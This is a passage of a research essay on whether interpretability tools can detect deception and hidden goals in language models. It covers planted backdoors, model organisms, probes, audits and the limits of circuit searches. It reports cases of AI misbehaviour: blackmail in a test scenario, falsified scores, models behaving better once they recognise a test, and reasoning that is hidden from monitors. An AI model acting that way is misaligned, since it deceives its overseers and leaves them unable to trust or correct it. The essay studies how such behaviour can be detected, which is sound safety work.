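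Much of the activity outside the J-space supports routine processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment with a Spanish passage in which researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. When the researchers removed the J-space altogether, the model could still retrieve facts from a text, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared.

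A new plan to deceive someone might appear in the lens because it would probably need several steps of reasoning, but a deceptive habit that training had reinforced many times might not. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility and do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to detect misalignment.

### Models made to misbehave

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, named after the animals that biologists study in laboratories. Researchers can use model organisms to check an auditor's answer, but the training method can affect how easy the models are to audit. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The easiest group was trained on invented documents, a method that was also part of the training for the cheating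 model that Gurnee and colleagues examined.

Szablewski and colleagues directly tested the effect of training. They taught small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They taught each quirk with seven training methods, which they adjusted so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens.

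For most combinations of quirk and tool, the results differed substantially between training methods. Mixing examples of the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how an unplanned habit might arise, often made the quirk harder to detect than adding it afterwards did. Quirks were generally much harder still to detect when a fresh model had learned them by imitating another model's answers. No training method consistently made quirks easiest to detect, so researchers can't correct for these differences with a standard downward adjustment. The models had only about a billion parameters, and a harmless quirk may differ internally from a concealed objective.

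Many of these tests also relied on comparing the trained model with the original. Kumar (2026) used the same approach in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* to find features that were active only when a planted trigger made a small model write insecure code. If a behaviour arose gradually during ordinary training, there may be no clean version of the model to compare against.

The lying experiments have a related limitation, because the prompt gave the model a reason to lie, whether an instruction, a threat or a game that rewarded dishonesty. The best evidence about unplanned misbehaviour comes from the unmodified Claude models, since nobody had trained Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail or Opus 4.6 to falsify scores. But the researchers had designed the blackmail scenario to tempt the model, and Opus 4.6's false values were visible in the file it edited. Neither case shows whether the lens would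 reveal an objective that arose in ordinary training and had not yet affected the model's behaviour.

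## Do local searches systematically miss deception and goal pursuit?

The limits of circuit searches suggest a general argument for distrusting a model that has passed an internal inspection. It has four premises:

1. Every circuit search is local in its inputs, the size of its changes, the number of parts it changes together, or its reach.
2. Deception and goal pursuit depend on computation that is distant in that same sense.
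3. Searches therefore miss these mechanisms systematically and not at random.
4. No other method in use would catch what the searches miss.

If all four premises are true, a search that finds no deceptive mechanism is weak evidence that a model is safe. The first premise is well supported, but the other three are only partly supported. Even if some of them are false, the search can still be weak evidence, because the strength of the evidence depends on how often the search would find a deceptive mechanism if the model had one.

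### Every search is local, but not in the same way

Nobody has explained a large language model across its whole training distribution, so the first premise is close to certain for these models. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind adds that most methods implicitly cover a single forward pass, although most of the interesting behaviour of leading models now involves long written reasoning. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from the weight-sparse transformer project, argues for trying to understand models fully, but acknowledges that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest available tests.

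However, a mechanism stays hidden only if every search a researcher runs misses it. A connection that disappears in an average over prompts may stand out in an attribution graph for the right prompt. A backup head that is missing from the graph may show up in conditional co-ablation, once the main heads are ablated. Attribution graphs and conditional co-ablation would both miss some mechanisms, such as a head that acts only after a rare phrase and has its own backup, because a researcher needs the phrase to find the head and must find the head before its backup.

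### Bottlenecks and borrowed machinery

Deception that survives testing is likely to be rare, since frequent deception is easy to notice. A model could also settle on a false account many sentences before it gives one. So deception could well be out of reach of a local search, but it doesn't have to be. A simple greedy search found 12 attention heads whose removal stopped Llama 3.1 8B from lying on instruction. That was an easy case, because the researchers had prompts that reliably produced the lie.

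A mechanism also has to affect the output to do harm, so it may have to pass through a place that researchers can read. Within a single forward pass, everything that affects the next token has to reach the residual stream at the last position. Gaperon's French trigger depended on many weak early heads, but replacing the residual stream vector at that position was enough to remove the switch to French. Researchers who can read that vector don't need to find every head that contributed to it.

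The best reply is that a signal can pass through a vector without being readable there. At the last layer, the vector mainly determines the next token, and it may look the same whether a "yes" is a lie or an honest answer. Earlier layers may reveal more about why the model gives that answer, but only to someone who knows what to look for. Language probes, for example, missed Gaperon's trigger signal in most of the middle and late layers.

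Better tools may reduce this problem. The Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" in the middle layers of a model that was about to invent a result. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that reads intermediate reasoning steps more reliably, though they present the result as preliminary. This version groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

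Written reasoning may be another bottleneck. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, explains why in *White-box Methods for AI Control*, a 2025 conversation with Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research. A model can carry out a ten-step plan much more easily by writing out one step at a time than by fitting every step into the fixed number of layers of a single forward pass. A model working at the limit of its ability would therefore probably have to write down intermediate results. Nanda still expects monitoring of written reasoning to fail eventually, because a model could easily work out that people read what it writes.

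There are already signs that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Models also reuse ordinary components. Gaperon's triggers, for example, use attention heads that also help produce ordinary German. A search could find those heads easily, but they would not look suspicious, because the only unusual part might be a weak connection that activates them at the wrong time. Reuse is therefore evidence that much of a deceptive mechanism would be easy to find, but the part that reveals the deception could still be distant.

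In May 2025, Nanda guessed that deception is part of a model's orderly computation rather than the long tail of special cases and partly learned patterns. Experiments on models that researchers made to misbehave can't settle whether he was right.

### Random and systematic misses

Repeating a search helps only if its misses vary between runs. Suppose each run finds 30% of deceptive mechanisms. Three runs would together find about 66% if each run had an independent 30% chance of finding each mechanism, but only 30% if every run found the same ones.

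Some misses are clearly systematic, such as those caused by redundancy or by averaging over prompts. But a search would miss a redundant circuit for grammar just as easily as one for deception. Searches would miss deception in particular only if deceptive mechanisms were especially likely to have the structures that searches miss. Researchers could test this by planting a deceptive behaviour and a harmless one in the same model, matching them for strength and frequency, and comparing how often a search finds each.

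What counts as a miss is also debatable. If part of a model does nothing on any tested input, an explanation that leaves it out is correct about those inputs, and the mistake is applying the explanation to others. On this view the search has no bias, and researchers need to test more inputs. But this argument doesn't apply when a search discards one of two active copies of a mechanism, or dozens of small contributions, because those parts did affect the tested outputs.

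Even for dormant parts, this defence does little to support a claim of safety, because such a claim must also cover untested inputs. The model may also behave better on the tested inputs than on others. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that in Anthropic's pre-release alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

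It is hard to verify that such an intervention removes only test awareness, so the 8% may not match the model's behaviour in real use. But a circuit search on the original tests would have examined only the computation behind good behaviour, and more tests of the same kind would not have helped. This result is the best evidence that local searches could systematically miss deception in particular.

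Training could make the bias worse. If developers penalise a model whenever a certain tool detects something suspicious, training may remove the behaviour, or only the signs that the tool detects. Any deceptive mechanisms that remain would be ones the tool misses, whatever their original structure.

### Detectors that need only one sign

A detector can catch a deceptive model from one reliable sign of deception, without a complete circuit. A probe can supply that sign with almost no extra computation, because it reuses activations the model has already computed. Clymer gave Nanda five seconds to say whether a very simple probe would work, and Nanda put the chance at 60%. A few months later, Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

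A probe requires the researcher to choose in advance which sign to look for, but some newer tools do not. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

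In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents with the baseline tools. However, the training does not directly reward faithfulness, so a plausible description could still be wrong.

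The main reply to the single-sign objection is that a reliable sign may be hard to find. Hu and colleagues point out that a model can represent information without using it. Language models encode some linguistic properties that their task doesn't require, so a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily show how much a property affects the model's behaviour. A sign that merely accompanies deception can still be useful, but the association may not hold in a new setting. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team had also expected probes built from dictionary features to work better on unfamiliar data, but these probes generally did not.

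A probe can also produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a probe flags 95% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones, and one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Google DeepMind suggests using probes as a first layer of monitoring and investigating the flagged cases with slower, more expensive methods.

Behavioural tests can also catch what a circuit search misses. In AuditBench, making the model write the user's messages helped the auditing agent more than most tools that read activations did. But these tests have weaknesses, especially against a model that recognises them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, warns in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse.

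Some safeguards don't depend on detecting deception. AI control researchers assume that a model may be misaligned and look for ways to get useful work from it while preventing it from taking catastrophic actions. For example, developers could deny it the access needed to disable its monitors.

The claim that nothing else would catch these mechanisms is therefore too strong, but the argument doesn't need it. If a circuit search would usually miss a deceptive mechanism, finding none is weak evidence that none exists, even if other tests could catch it. Those other tests affect how much we should trust a model that has passed all of them.

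### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is deceptive after a clean result:

P(deceptive | clean) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the probability before the search that the model contains a deceptive mechanism. The catch rate c is the probability that the search finds such a mechanism if one exists, and f is the probability of a false alarm if none exists.

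Suppose p is 10% and there are no false alarms. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are deceptive. A search that catches 90% of them misses 10, and the 900 non-deceptive models also pass, so 10 of the 910 models with clean results are deceptive, or 1.1%. If the deceptive mechanisms are of a hidden kind that the search catches only 30% of the time, it misses 70, and 70 of the 970 models with clean results are deceptive, or 7.2%. A clean result therefore lowers the risk by about 89% in the first case but only about 28% in the second.

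False alarms affect the risk after a clean result much less. If the search with the 90% catch rate also wrongly flagged a fifth of honest models, that risk would rise only from 1.1% to 1.4%.

The catch rate is the main unknown, partly because it is an average over different kinds of mechanism. Suppose half of the 100 deceptive models have mechanisms that are easy to find and half have hidden ones. The search misses 5 of the easy cases and 35 of the hidden ones, so its overall catch rate is 60%, and a model with a clean result still has a 4.3% chance of being deceptive. Seven eighths of the deceptive models it misses have hidden mechanisms. Nobody knows the real proportions of easy and hidden cases, because nobody has a representative sample of models that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

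Planted mechanisms are the best available substitute. Researchers know what was planted, so they can count a tool's failures and compare it with other tools. AuditBench reports average success rates of 51.3% on its easiest models and 22.2% on its hardest. If these were the rates at which an audit detects a hidden mechanism, an audit that found nothing would lower a 10% risk to 5.1% or 8.0%, respectively. This is only a rough conversion, because the auditing agent always submitted guesses and so never reported finding nothing.

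Showing that a search is highly reliable would also take many more planted mechanisms. If a search found 20 out of 20, researchers could be 95% confident only that its catch rate was above 86%. A search that found nothing would lower a 10% risk to below 0.1% only if its catch rate exceeded 99.1%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 330 planted mechanisms, all of them found.

Even a perfect score would apply only to mechanisms like the planted ones. A larger sample would reduce chance error, but it wouldn't make behaviours that researchers trained into a model any more like those that arose by accident. Researchers could learn more by giving some planted mechanisms rare triggers, adding backups to others, spreading others over many components, and separating cause from effect by thousands of tokens. If the catch rate fell sharply in these cases, the search would have the blind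 spots that the argument predicts. The experiment still couldn't show how often deception takes these forms in practice.

### How complete an understanding to aim for

The most prominent case for optimism is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and wrote that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. His evidence included progress in tracing circuits and the audit in which teams found a planted flaw.

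Amodei considers behaviour alone an unreliable guide to whether a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model could also deceive the tests. He compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. Researchers had identified more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he writes that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

Nanda responded in May 2025 that he expected neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, though he had once believed that interpretability was a realistic way to get them, perhaps the only one. He agreed that behavioural tests were deeply flawed, but argued that interpretability was just as flawed. Its tools miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing. To show that a model contains no deceptive circuit, they would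 also need to know how much of the model they had to understand, and even 99% might not be enough. Nanda was more hopeful that interpretability could provide evidence of misalignment when it exists.

The two positions use different standards, so they are closer than they appear. Amodei's goal for 2027 was to detect most problems, whereas Nanda suggested that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. A search that caught 90% of deceptive models could meet Amodei's standard but would fall far short of Nanda's.

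Nanda still wanted interpretability in a portfolio of safeguards, provided that it caught different cases from the other methods. Suppose behavioural tests catch half of the 100 deceptive models in the earlier example and a circuit search catches 30. The chance that a model passing both is deceptive depends on which 30 the search catches. If the tests also catch all 30, the chance is 5.3%, the same as after the tests alone. If the two methods succeed independently, it falls to 3.7%. If the tests miss all 30, it falls to 2.2%.

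In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. It cited disappointing progress, persistent errors in trained dictionaries, and self-repair. The team now chooses practical problems on which it can measure success, such as uncovering a goal planted in a model, and tries the simplest methods first. It still regards complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

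*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replies that future AI may be very different from current models, and that a safeguard is more likely to keep working if researchers understand why it works. A comment on the essay objects that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. This objection applies directly to local explanations. The comment adds that self-repair and attention heads that oppose the right answer make even approximate versions of such arguments difficult in practice.

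Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had shifted substantially over the previous year from trying to understand models fully towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 18 months. This work includes monitoring a model's activations for misaligned thinking that the model does not put into words, and finding the causes of real incidents. According to Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), Amodei now wants more time for safety work.

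Google DeepMind describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model has put a security flaw into important code, for example, the team wants to know whether the model was scheming or merely confused. Local methods are much better suited to this task than to a general search for deception, because researchers know the relevant prompt and the mechanism was active on it. Incriminating the model requires good evidence for one harmful mechanism. Clearing it of deliberate wrongdoing is harder, even in a single incident, because an attribution graph that shows an innocent mistake may leave another cause hidden in its error terms.
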